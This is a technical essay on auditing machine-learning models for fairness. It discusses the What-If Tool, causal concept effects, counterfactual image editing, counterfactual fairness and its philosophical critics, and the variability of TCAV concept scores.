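One of the paper's three case studies concerns stop-and-frisk practices in Boston. MIT students used a police data set with over 150,000 records of encounters from 2011 to 2015 to train a linear classifier to predict whether the officer had searched or frisked the person. The inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and place, and the officer's name.

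The students used the tool to examine individual records, especially those with scores near 0.5. For many of these records, the nearest counterfactual example differed only in the officer, apart from the date and time. The students hadn't planned to study the officers. They concluded that age, gender and race were important, as they had expected, but that the officer mattered most.

The distance rule makes this kind of discovery likely. Suppose one record differs from the selected record only in the officer, another differs only in race, and the model's prediction changes for both. The tool will almost always show the one with the different officer. Boston's records may not be spread evenly over exactly 100 officers, but a difference in a feature with that many common values still adds very little to the distance. How often the officer turned up in these comparisons is therefore weak evidence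 about whether the officer mattered more than race.

The rule can't change a prediction, though. If two records differ only in the officer, date and time, and the model gives them different predictions, at least one of those three must have caused the difference. Changing only the officer and rerunning the model would show whether that was enough to change the prediction. So the pairs are good evidence that the model used the officer's identity, or at least the date or time, but they don't support the ranking well. Records with scores near 0.5 also need only a small change in score to cross the threshold, so even a fairly small effect could have changed many of these predictions.

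In a linear classifier, replacing one officer with another changes every record's raw score by the same amount, the difference between the two officers' weights. The students could have compared the features more directly by comparing these differences with the difference between the weights for two races. They would still have needed some caution, because an officer with few recorded encounters could get an extreme weight by chance.

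The model's linear form also limits what it can show about race. Unless the students added combinations of features, each officer raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, no matter whom the officer stopped. Such a model can represent an officer who frisks everyone more often, but not one who frisks Black people more often than white people in the same circumstances. It could therefore show a large effect for officers and a smaller one for race even if some officers discriminated seriously.

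The model is also only an imitation of the police department's decisions. The students wanted to use it to study questions about those decisions that couldn't be answered directly from the records, and Wexler and colleagues present this as an advantage of the tool. The results are only reliable if the model reproduces the decisions well, and they give no accuracy figure for it. Even a perfect imitation would cover only encounters that officers recorded, so it couldn't show whether the police were more likely to stop some people in the first place.

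### Comparing groups and moving thresholds

The tool's "Performance + Fairness" tab deals with groups instead of single cases. The user picks the column with the true outcome and an attribute to divide people by, and the tool calculates the accuracy and the rate of each kind of error for every group. It can also divide people by two attributes at once, which can show when a model performs acceptably for women overall and for Black people overall but badly for Black women. Wexler and colleagues cite Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that three commercial image classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women.

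The user can then move the decision threshold for each group by hand, or have the tool choose. Five settings are available:

- Single threshold: everyone faces the same threshold.
- Group thresholds: each group gets the threshold that minimises the cost of errors within it.
- Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy: each group gets its own threshold, chosen to satisfy the fairness measure as nearly as possible.

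All five use a cost ratio, which sets how bad a wrong approval is relative to a wrong rejection. With the default ratio of 1, the single threshold is the one that gives the highest accuracy on the loaded data.

For demographic parity, the tool tries thresholds for the first group from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step it finds the threshold for every other group that comes closest to the same rate of favourable predictions. It then keeps the combination with the fewest errors, or with the lowest weighted total of errors if the user has changed the cost ratio.

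In the census walkthrough, readers imagine that the income model approves loans. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, it would approve 28% of the men and 10% of the women. The tool reached demographic parity by setting the threshold at 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women, which approved 16% of each group. This change wrongly rejected more men and wrongly approved more women. For anyone who scored between 0.12 and 0.78, the decision depended entirely on the recorded sex.

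None of this changes the model. Like the remedy Hardt and colleagues proposed, the adjustment is made after training and needs only the model's score and the person's group. It is therefore easy to apply to an existing system, but it leaves whatever produced the unequal scores in place. A user who presses the button learns only what would be lost by imposing parity on the loaded cases.

### Two meanings of equal opportunity

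The paper's description of equal opportunity doesn't match the usual definition. Wexler and colleagues cite Hardt and colleagues for it, but their table defines it as similar percentages of correct predictions among "those data points predicted as positive classifications". That is precision, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the share of selected people who merit selection. Hardt and colleagues use the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the share of people meriting selection who are selected.

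Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and 50 of each are qualified. A model selects 50 men, 45 of them qualified, and 20 women, 18 of them qualified. Precision is 90% for both sexes, so the model passes the test as worded in the table. But it selects 90% of the qualified men and only 36% of the qualified women.

The error is probably in the table, not the software. Robinson (2019), in *Building ML models for everyone*, a Google guide to the tool, writes that the equal opportunity setting ensures an equal true positive rate. Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an earlier interactive page on loan decisions, also compares people who would pay back a loan. But the mistake is easy to make. Weinberger, in *Playing with AI Fairness*, an essay on the tool's website, first defines the measure correctly and then describes it as requiring the model to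 be wrong equally often about the people it approves. An auditor can avoid the problem by calculating both figures from the error tables the tool displays for each group.

Even the correct definition of equal opportunity fits the Boston case badly. The students reported that in their equal opportunity analysis, white people had the greatest advantage, Asian people had a significant disadvantage, and Black people had a slight one. But the "positive" prediction in their model was a search or frisk, which few people would call an opportunity. Y also recorded whether the police had frisked someone, not whether they had good reason to, so the analysis uses the police's own decisions as the standard.

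### Small groups and large files

In the census sample of 500, only 18 of the 161 women actually had a high income. The true positive rate for women depends on those 18 people, so a single changed prediction moves it by 5.6 percentage points. If the model identified nine of them, the estimate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 73%. Dividing the women by race as well makes the estimates much less reliable. If about 84% of the 18 are white, as in the walkthrough's larger sample, only about three are not. Thresholds chosen to equalise such rates may fit these few people but fail to equalise the rates in another sample of 500.

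The software could have handled more cases. Wexler and colleagues estimated that an ordinary laptop could handle about 100,000 records with 10 to 100 features each. In January 2021 the developers announced a version that could take ten times as many cases. Google PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the capacity for tables and short texts as hundreds of thousands.

The What-If Tool can do much less with images. The paper gives a limit of about 2,000 small pictures (78 by 64 pixels), and the later guidance mentions only a few hundred. A user can replace a whole picture but can't edit the sex or skin tone of the person in it, and there are no partial dependence plots for images. The default distance ignores any feature that is different in every record, which normally includes the picture. Someone auditing a face classifier can still compare error rates across groups if the photographs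 have labels, but they would need edited photographs or a method like TCAV to examine how the classifier responds to a visual concept. The tool's automatic fairness thresholds work only for models with two classes.

The evidence that the tool helps people comes mainly from its developers. In the remaining case study, an engineer compared two models that predicted a health measurement and noticed that one nearly always gave higher values. The cause was a bug that had swapped the first and last measurements in its training data. This bug and the missing feature are convincing evidence that the tool can help developers find mistakes. Neither bug had anything to do with fairness, and no one compared the tool's users with people who looked for the same problems another way.

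### What replaced it

Google has largely stopped developing the What-If Tool. In November 2022, one of its developers told a user in the *What-If Tool* Google Group that there were no plans to add the kind of features the user wanted. In the release notes for version 2.13 of TensorBoard, the dashboard that originally included the tool, Google calls it "unsupported" and directs users to the Learning Interpretability Tool. People can still install the What-If Tool in a notebook using Google PAIR's *witwidget* package, whose latest release in November 2026 was still version 1.8.1.

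The What-If Tool's replacement, Google PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, began as the Language Interpretability Tool, which Google announced in November 2020 for models that process text. It now accepts text, images and tables. Users can edit a case by hand or have the program generate variations, for example to check whether a model behaves consistently when a pronoun's gender changes. They can also divide the data into groups and compare two models. The program also includes TCAV, so an analyst with access to a network's activations can compute a concept score and rerun edited cases in the same tool.

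The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) isn't a full substitute for the What-If Tool for someone auditing a loan model. LIT's home page describes its support for tables and images as preliminary and recommends the What-If Tool for general-purpose models, even though TensorBoard now directs What-If Tool users to LIT. Recent work on LIT has concentrated on language models, including an October 2024 release that let users examine how models such as Gemini and Llama respond to the wording of a prompt.

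Other research groups have built interfaces specifically for fairness. *Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews several of them alongside the What-If Tool. FairVis suggests subgroups to examine, which helps when users don't know which combination of attributes to check. Silva draws a graph of possible causal links between features, so users can look for paths from a protected attribute to the prediction. Nakao and colleagues observed that most such work serves data scientists and leaves out experts in the field where the model is used. After workshops with six data scientists and six loan officers, they designed their own interface for investigating loan decisions.

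## What does it mean to change one attribute and leave the rest alone?

The What-If Tool lets an auditor change the entry for sex in a table, but a photograph has no such entry. Someone editing a photograph has to decide what the same person would look like with a different sex, and whether the hair, make-up and clothes should change too. The same question arises with a table, because a person's job, income and working hours may also depend on sex.

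### The causal effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, set out to measure how much a classifier's output changes when a concept appears in an image or disappears from it and nothing else changes. They call the average change the causal concept effect, or CaCE. For an image I, a classifier output f(I) between 0 and 1, and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the definition is

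CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E stands for an average. The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that we set the value of C instead of observing it. This matters when concepts tend to occur together. If street scenes with cars usually contain bicycles too, a bicycle detector will give higher scores to pictures with cars, even if the cars have no influence on it. Comparing pictures with and without cars would then make cars look important. Under do(car = 0), we edit the cars out of the same pictures and leave the bicycles in, and the detector's output should hardly change.

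Goyal and colleagues showed the difference with pictures that each contain one red or green bar, which a network classified as horizontal or vertical. Because a computer drew the pictures, the researchers could change a bar's colour and keep its position and width the same. When each class had equal numbers of red and green bars, the trained network's predictions did not depend on colour, and the CaCE was zero. The researchers then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still gave the same prediction for a bar whether it was red or green. The CaCE was again zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

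They repeated the test with other proportions, some extreme enough that the network did come to rely on colour. The table also gives the difference between the network's average outputs for unedited red and green bars.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | CaCE | Difference between red and green bars | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.00 | about 0.80 | 1.00 |
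| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The 0.80 is calculated from the proportions, not reported, and assumes that the classes are the same size and the network classifies every bar correctly. The TCAV score is 1.00 both for a network that ignores colour and for one whose output changes by 0.58 on average when the colour is changed.

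Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class probably made the TCAV score misleading. This could have happened in at least two ways. If the probe set came from the biased pictures, most of its red bars were horizontal, so the vector for "red" may partly have represented "horizontal". Or the network may still have responded very slightly to colour, which can be enough for a score of 1.0 because TCAV doesn't measure the size of the response. If the network is already nearly certain, such a response hardly affects the probability. For instance, raising the difference between the logits from 8 to 8.5 increases the probability from 99.97% to 99.98%.

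The gradient in TCAV measures how the network responds, but correlations can enter through the vector, which may not represent the concept alone. Goyal and colleagues' description of TCAV as relying purely on correlations is therefore not quite accurate. Nor is it quite accurate to describe CaCE as a move from correlation to causality, as *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) does.

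The column of unedited differences matters more for a fairness audit than it does in the original paper, which uses it as a baseline that overstates the importance of colour. Suppose red bars are women, green bars are men and "horizontal" means "approve". The network in the second row then approves 90% of the women and 10% of the men, although its CaCE for sex is zero. The 80-point difference is weak evidence about whether the network uses sex, but demographic parity forbids it.

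### When a generator has to make the edit

A photograph is harder to redraw than a coloured bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds an image from it. Their network also took the class and the concept as inputs. In one method, they drew a random code, generated one image with the concept and one without it, and compared the classifier's outputs. In the other, they computed the code for a real image and used it to generate a version with the concept reversed.

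They could check the estimates wherever they controlled how the images were made. Besides the test with bars, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, varying how often it appeared in each. Across the eight networks in these two tests, the first method was never off by more than about 0.06. The second was much less reliable. For one network trained on bars, it estimated an effect of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39, and for two of the four trained on bathrooms and showers, it estimated about half the true effect or less. On coloured handwritten digits, both methods had errors of at most 0.005 on true effects between 0.058 and 0.094. The second method's errors are a problem for an audit because it is the one that could show what would happen to a particular person's photograph.

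Goyal and colleagues also tested a network that classifies celebrities as men or women, with blonde hair as the concept. They did not know the true effect, so they used an estimate from another image generator, StarGAN, as the standard. The second method's estimate was within about 0.01 of StarGAN's. This agreement is encouraging, but both generators could be making the same mistake.

The generator can also bring back the confounding that CaCE is supposed to remove. It learns from the classifier's training images, so if bicycles nearly always appear next to cars in those images, a request for a bicycle may produce a car as well. The measured effect of the bicycle then includes the effect of the car. Goyal and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. On the digits,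 changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. They added that passing these checks does not prove an estimate correct, though failing them suggests that it is badly wrong.

Their tests were also fairly easy. The concept was correlated mainly with the class, which the generator received as a separate input, and the pasted object always had the same size and position. In their example of a harder case, an auditor wants to know how "male" affects a doctor classifier, and would ideally replace each male doctor with a woman dressed and positioned the same way. In photographs, being male is correlated with many other visible differences, most of them unlabeled.

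### Edited faces and X-rays

*Gender Slopes* (2020) tested classifiers for fairness by editing faces, changing cues to gender or race while trying to preserve details such as an open mouth. Many newer editors are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. These models make much more convincing pictures, but they can still change things the user wanted to keep.

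Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, traced one cause to a common way of making edits stronger. At each step, the model makes one estimate that uses a description of the image's attributes and another that doesn't. It then combines them:

guided estimate = plain estimate + ω × (described estimate − plain estimate)

With ω = 1, the model follows the description as written. A higher ω exaggerates the description, which helps make the requested change visible. But the description covers every attribute, so a setting that makes a face look more male may also make it look younger or widen its smile, if "young" and "smiling" are in the description. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. They give each group of attributes its own ω, so the user can strengthen "male" and leave the rest alone. The user still has to specify which attributes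 the edit should affect.

In chest X-rays, it is difficult to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) assumed that age can cause pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, so making a patient older could also add fluid to the image. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) edited X-rays by changing a text prompt and made no such assumption, but changing the age still affected the effusion. The generator may have learned a real effect of age, or only that the two occurred together in one hospital's records. If an auditor then finds that editing a patient's age changes the diagnosis, the change in fluid may be responsible.

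Editing less of the image is safer. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 photographs of people in six occupations, with ten versions of each covering five racial groups and two sexes. The researchers changed the face and tried to keep the clothes, pose, lighting and background the same. The face showed the intended race and sex in 97.9% of the 480 images.

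They used the images to test five models that answer questions about pictures. When asked which of two versions of a photograph showed the higher earner, the models tended to choose men, and when asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching, they tended to choose women. For earnings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were on average 0.434 away from an even split, out of a possible 0.5, which means the favoured group won about 93% of the comparisons in a typical pairing. A rate this high does not necessarily mean a large bias, because the models had to choose one picture and a slight but consistent preference can decide every comparison. Better evidence comes from the salaries the models recommended, which could change with the face even when the biography stayed the same, most of all for chief executives.

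Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's results on the edited photographs with its results on ordinary, unmatched ones. Its salary estimates differed more between groups in the ordinary photographs, which suggests that clothes and surroundings account for some of the difference there. The pattern was less consistent for education estimates. Some edits may also have altered a person's apparent age or expression, and keeping the body fixed can leave a man's face on what looks like a woman's body. Chen and colleagues sensibly limit their conclusions to disparities under "this specific face-editing protocol".

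In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked edited images more strictly. They used a diffusion model to change the sex of people in 1,352 photographs and asked five reviewers to judge each result. Of these, 374 (28%) passed, and a second group of reviewers found that at least 96% of those showed the intended sex. The model tended to remove make-up when it made women look like men. The researchers allowed this, so some of the measured effect of sex may be an effect of make-up.

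They then tested a classifier that detects blond hair. Editing a photograph to change the person's sex changed the classifier's prediction in 10.26% of cases. After the researchers trained the classifier to treat the two versions of each person alike, the figure fell to 2.53%. But the classifier did not become fairer to men and women as groups, as measured by its error rates. The researchers calculated the gap in error rates between men and women who were actually blond, and the same gap for everyone else. The larger of the two gaps was 47.10 percentage points before the training and 51.01 afterwards.

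The researchers' explanation is that the classifier came to rely more on hair length. Long hair is more common among women in these photographs, and the earlier edits had not changed it. When the researchers edited only hair length, 15.27% of the original classifier's predictions changed, compared with 20.37% after the training. A different training method, designed to prevent this shift, reduced the figure for hair length to 10.85% and the gap between the sexes to 13.23 points. With this method, 4.44% of predictions still changed when the researchers edited sex, and accuracy fell from 95.53% to 93.08%.

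Jung and colleagues describe hair length as correlated with sex but not caused by it. That is reasonable if "sex" means facial features such as beards and jawlines, which don't affect hair length. But many women wear their hair long because of social custom. If that counts as an effect of sex, a proper edit should often shorten the hair as well, and the 2.53% measures the wrong thing.

### A lender that never looks at sex

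The same disagreement can arise with simple tabular data. A lender might give every applicant 60 points, subtract 10 for part-time work and approve anyone with at least 55. It would then approve full-time workers, who score 60, and reject part-time workers, who score 50. Half of the women who apply work part time, compared with a tenth of the men.

An attribute flip changes the recorded sex and leaves the other recorded features as they were. It never changes a decision here, because the lender's formula doesn't contain sex. Yet the lender approves 50% of the women and 90% of the men.

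Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a stricter standard. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Their definition requires that

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′. Here A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual value and X is everything else in the file. Ŷ[A←a′] is the prediction the model would have made if A had been a′, including the effects of anything else that this would have changed. An attribute flip leaves out those further changes.

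To calculate them, one needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature arises from other features and from unrecorded background factors. Suppose that sex does affect working hours. In one such model, each person has a background number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A woman works part time if U is below 0.5, and a man does if it is below 0.1. This reproduces the proportions among the applicants. For a woman who works part time, the calculation has three steps:

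1. Infer the background factors. Since she works part time, her U lies between 0 and 0.5.
2. Change her sex to male and keep U the same.
3. Work out what follows. As a man, she would work part time only if U is below 0.1, which has a probability of 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

So there is an 80% chance that she would have worked full time and got the loan. The lender fails the test.

Now suppose that sex has no effect on hours. Perhaps the lender finds most of its female customers through a shop that employs many part-timers, while its male customers come from a factory. Changing a woman's sex then leaves her hours unchanged, so the lender passes, even though its formula and records are the same in both cases. Kusner and colleagues prove the general rule that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things the protected attribute doesn't affect.

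Even people who agree that sex affects working hours can disagree about whether the lender is fair. Someone might argue that part-time workers earn less and that a lender may take this into account whatever the reason. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of their standard that allow a protected attribute to influence the decision in some ways. We can't determine from statistics whether the effect through working hours is acceptable, but if it is, the lender passes after all.

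The 80% also depends on a causal model that the lender's records cannot confirm. In a different model, the factors that determine a woman's hours are unrelated to the hours she would have worked as a man, so her chance of working full time as a man is 90%, the same as for any man. Both models match the records perfectly. Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions generally cannot be falsified, even with experiments on every variable, and recommend treating them as provisional.

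### When a flip condemns a fair model

The lender passes an attribute flip but may still be unfair. The reverse can also happen. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by car colour and ignores race will overcharge members of this group.

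Suppose a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to a particular racial group. A driver in that group with a liking of 3 has an aggressiveness of 2. A fair insurer can subtract the 1 and base the price on 2. If an auditor changes only the recorded race, the insurer no longer subtracts the 1 and bases the price on 3, so it appears to discriminate. In the causal model, changing the driver's race would also lower the liking for red cars to 2, and the price would stay the same. The insurer needs to use race to be fair by this causal standard, but doing so makes it fail the auditor's test.

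Another problem with CaCE is that it is an average, so opposite effects on different people can cancel out, as they can in a TCAV score. Kusner and colleagues gave this cancellation as a reason for defining fairness person by person instead of through average effects.

Applying their standard can make predictions less accurate. In a study of 21,790 law students, they wanted to predict first-year grades but believed that race and sex had affected both the entrance test scores and the earlier grades, so they could not safely use any recorded feature as it was. One of their solutions was to estimate an unrecorded quantity they called "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. The typical prediction error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data. Another version, with stronger assumptions, had an error of 0.918. These increases of about 6% and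 5% are modest, but the predictions are fair only if the assumed causal model is right.

Researchers have also disputed whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity. The title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) contradicts an earlier title's claim that counterfactual fairness "is basically demographic parity". A model that meets one standard often meets the other. If nothing influences both a person's sex and the other features, women would have been approved at the same rate as actual men had they been men. A counterfactually fair model would make the same decision about each woman either way, so it must approve women and men at the same rate.

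Equal approval rates don't guarantee that changing a person's sex would leave the decision unchanged. A lender that approved women with even account numbers and men with odd ones would approve about half of each sex, but changing anyone's sex would reverse the decision. Even if changing sex wouldn't alter any decision, the rates can differ when a feature is correlated with sex for some reason other than being an effect of it. Jung and colleagues think hair length is such a feature, which would explain how their classifier could respond so little to edits of sex and still treat the sexes so differently.

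### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

"Counterfactual" has a different meaning in these calculations than in the What-If Tool, where the nearest counterfactual example is another person in the data. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, trace the two meanings to two traditions. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker judged a statement about what would have happened by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours. Pearl and others change one variable in a causal model and work out the consequences.

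For a woman whom the imaginary lender rejected because she works part time, the methods give different answers.

| Method | What differs from her actual case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | Her recorded sex | Still rejected |
| Nearest counterfactual example | The person (another woman, who works full time) | Approved |
| Causal counterfactual, if sex affects hours | Her sex and possibly her hours | 80% or 90% chance of approval, depending on the model |
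| Causal counterfactual, if sex doesn't affect hours | Her sex | Still rejected |

The nearest counterfactual example is useful to an applicant who wants to know what might get her the loan. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that similarity is too vague to settle what would have happened, because people can rank possible worlds differently and reach opposite conclusions. They borrow the example of President Nixon and the nuclear button. Pressing it would presumably have led to a nuclear war, yet a world in which the button failed would be much more similar to ours than one after a nuclear war. Causal models don't entirely avoid the problem, since someone still has to choose the variables and decide which ones affect which.

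### Can sex or race change by itself?

A more basic objection is that the change these methods require may not make sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Causal analysts usually draw one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to the choice of department, which also affects admission. They can then ask how sex affects admission when the choice of department stays fixed.

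This assumes modularity, which means that one of these causal links can be changed without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails for sex. They compare sex to being Catholic. Attending Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of being Catholic, so it would be odd to call them separate effects of it. If every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. In the same way, they argue, the expectation that men do mathematics and women don't is part of what sex means as a social status. An analyst who asks how sex would affect admissions if men and women applied to mathematics at the same rate is asking about a world in which sex means something else, and the answer may reveal little about discrimination in this one.

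They also ask why sex discrimination is worse than an irrational dislike of attached earlobes. Rejecting someone for their earlobes may be unkind or foolish, but sex, unlike earlobes, determines which careers people encourage you to pursue. In their view, this makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. A method that strips away these social patterns to isolate "sex itself" removes the reason for caring about sex discrimination.

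Kasirzadeh and Smart make a related argument about race. If there are no races, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If history and power created racial categories, one can't change a person's race and keep the rest of their life the same. They conclude that the method may work only if race is a biological attribute, a view they reject. This conclusion seems hasty, because someone who thinks society creates racial categories can still ask how an employer would have treated an applicant if the employer had believed the applicant was white.

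Kusner and colleagues had already given a similar reply. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and see a change of race in a causal model as shorthand for many narrower changes. Some of these are easy to make. For example, researchers can change the race that employers perceive by putting different names on otherwise identical job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed account of what people perceive as race, but an experimenter can test whether employers respond differently to two names without one. The experimenter only has to avoid claiming that the names represent everything race involves.

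Other defenders of causal models, including Pearl, argue that a cause can be real even if nobody can manipulate it. This doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. They accept that one could tell an admissions officer about a Catholic who never goes to Mass, but they doubt that the officer's reaction would show the effect of Catholicism without the Mass.

The reply about names is stronger for someone auditing a model than for someone studying society. The model receives numbers, and an auditor can change one number or one face and keep the rest. The result shows how the model responds to that input, whatever kind of thing sex and race turn out to be. The objection still applies if the auditor claims that a particular woman would have got the loan if she were a man.

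On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, the lender might be acting on sex whenever it penalises part-time work, if working part time is part of what being a woman means in that society. They add that showing the practice is wrong would also take a moral argument. They want researchers to diagram what makes up a social category, but they leave open how to decide what to include. An auditor who followed their advice would probably face the disagreement about part-time work again, this time over whether it is part of being a woman or an effect of being one.

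Kasirzadeh and Smart offer something easier to use, a list of questions to answer before making a counterfactual claim. The questions include what the analyst takes race or gender to be, who was consulted about that, and what justifies keeping nearly everything else about a person fixed. The last question matters most for the imaginary lender, because working hours decide every application. An auditor who reports that changing sex altered no decisions should also report that working hours were kept the same.

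## Would another auditor get the same concept score?

Suppose two auditors test the same hiring model for the concept "female" at the same layer. Each collects photographs of women and a set of random pictures, trains CAVs and reports a TCAV score. Any difference between the scores comes from the auditors' choices or from chance. Repeated runs can account for most of the variation from the random pictures. The photographs of women are a bigger problem because they normally stay the same in every run.

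### More random pictures, same disagreement

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much a CAV depends on the random examples. They kept the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, N, grow, since labelled concept examples are usually scarce and random ones are easy to get. They measured variability by adding up the variances of the CAV's entries over repeated draws of the random examples.

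For CAVs trained by logistic regression, a common linear classifier, they proved that this variance falls in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance. The main assumption is that some random examples lie in every direction from the average of the concept examples. An input's conceptual sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

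The TCAV score can still be unstable, because it depends only on the sign of each input's sensitivity to the concept. In an invented example, a class has ten inputs, and two auditors estimate the inputs' sensitivities, first with 100 random examples and then with 10,000.

| Inputs | Auditor A, N = 100 | Auditor B, N = 100 | Auditor A, N = 10,000 | Auditor B, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four inputs | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.502 | 0.497 |
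| Four inputs | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| Two inputs | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.301 | −0.298 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.186 | 0.092 | 0.145 | 0.135 |
| TCAV score | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The extra examples cut every error to a tenth of its previous size, so the auditors now nearly agree on each sensitivity. Their scores are still as far apart as before, because the four inputs in the second row have a true sensitivity of zero, and an estimate barely above zero counts as much toward the score as one of 0.5.

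Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points. Few real inputs have a sensitivity of exactly zero, and the sign of any other input's sensitivity will settle if N is large enough, but that may take far more examples than an auditor has. Their explanation is informal and unproved, but it fits their experiments on images, tables and text, in which the variance of the score levelled off either immediately or after a short decline. Borderline points are probably most common when a model makes little use of the concept, so the score for sex may be least repeatable when the model barely responds to sex.

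In one experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau trained a small network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and used the column for sex to pick examples of the concept "female". They varied N from 10 to 300. With logistic regression, the curve they fitted to the CAV's variance at one hidden layer falls from 0.76 to 0.10. With a linear support vector machine, the default classifier in the original TCAV code, the curve for the network's input layer falls only from 0.75 to 0.61. The comparison isn't clean because the layers differ, but it suggests that the 1/N rule can be a poor guide to how the standard software behaves. The theory assumes that training finds the best possible boundary, which may not happen in practice.

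The "female" score varied a lot from run to run. At the input layer, again with the default type of classifier, its fitted variance leveled off at 0.071, which is a standard deviation of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two auditors who each did a single run could easily get scores of 0.3 and 0.7. For textures such as "striped" in an image classifier, the standard deviation was only about 0.06 or 0.07. The experiment measured how much the scores varied, so it doesn't show whether the network's predictions depended on sex.

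### Several modest runs or one large one

An auditor with a limited supply of random examples can use them all to train one CAV or divide them among several. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them if the aim is a stable TCAV score. The average of *s* independent runs has 1/*s* of the variance of a single run. If the score from a run of 100 random examples has a standard deviation of 0.27, dividing 2,000 examples into 20 such runs and averaging the scores would reduce it to 0.27/√20, or about 0.06. For uses that need an accurate direction, such as removing a concept from a model, they recommend more examples per run.

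Kim and colleagues' usual 500 runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.012 if the runs were independent. The choice of random examples should therefore make little difference for anyone who follows the original procedure.

A repeatable score can still be misleading. *α-TCAV* objects that smaller runs produce noisier CAVs, which pull the average score towards 0.5. Suppose an input's true sensitivity is positive and twice as large as the standard error from a CAV trained on all the available examples. That CAV will get the sign right 97.7% of the time. If the auditor splits the examples among ten runs, each run's standard error is √10 (about 3.2) times larger, and each run gets the sign right only 73.6% of the time. So two auditors with the same data will tend to report different scores if they split it differently. When random examples are plentiful, an auditor can do many runs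 and make each one large.

### A curve instead of a count

The remedy in *α-TCAV* is to score each sensitivity S as Φ(αS) instead of as 0 or 1. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when S is zero. A larger α makes the curve steeper, and as α grows without limit, the result approaches the original TCAV score.

The right steepness depends on how noisy each sensitivity is. The auditor estimates the standard deviation τ of each input's sensitivity over repeated draws of the examples, then computes

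score = average over the class of Φ(κS/τ)

The method offers two main choices for κ. With κ = 1, each term is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, assuming that the errors are normally distributed and that all true values were equally plausible beforehand. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of *s* separate runs but needs only one CAV. Its variance is provably never larger than that of the average if the CAVs are normally distributed and their covariance is known. For an input with a true sensitivity of zero, the variance is a third lower when *s* is 2 and about 36% lower when *s* is very large. In practice the auditor must estimate the covariance, so the guarantee may not hold exactly.

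In the example above, suppose that when N = 100, τ is 0.10 for the four borderline inputs and much smaller than the sensitivity for the others. With κ = 1, each borderline input counts as 0.84 for the first auditor and 0.16 for the second, so the scores are 0.74 and 0.46 instead of 0.8 and 0.4. With κ = 1/3, which matches the average of ten runs, the scores are 0.65 and 0.55.

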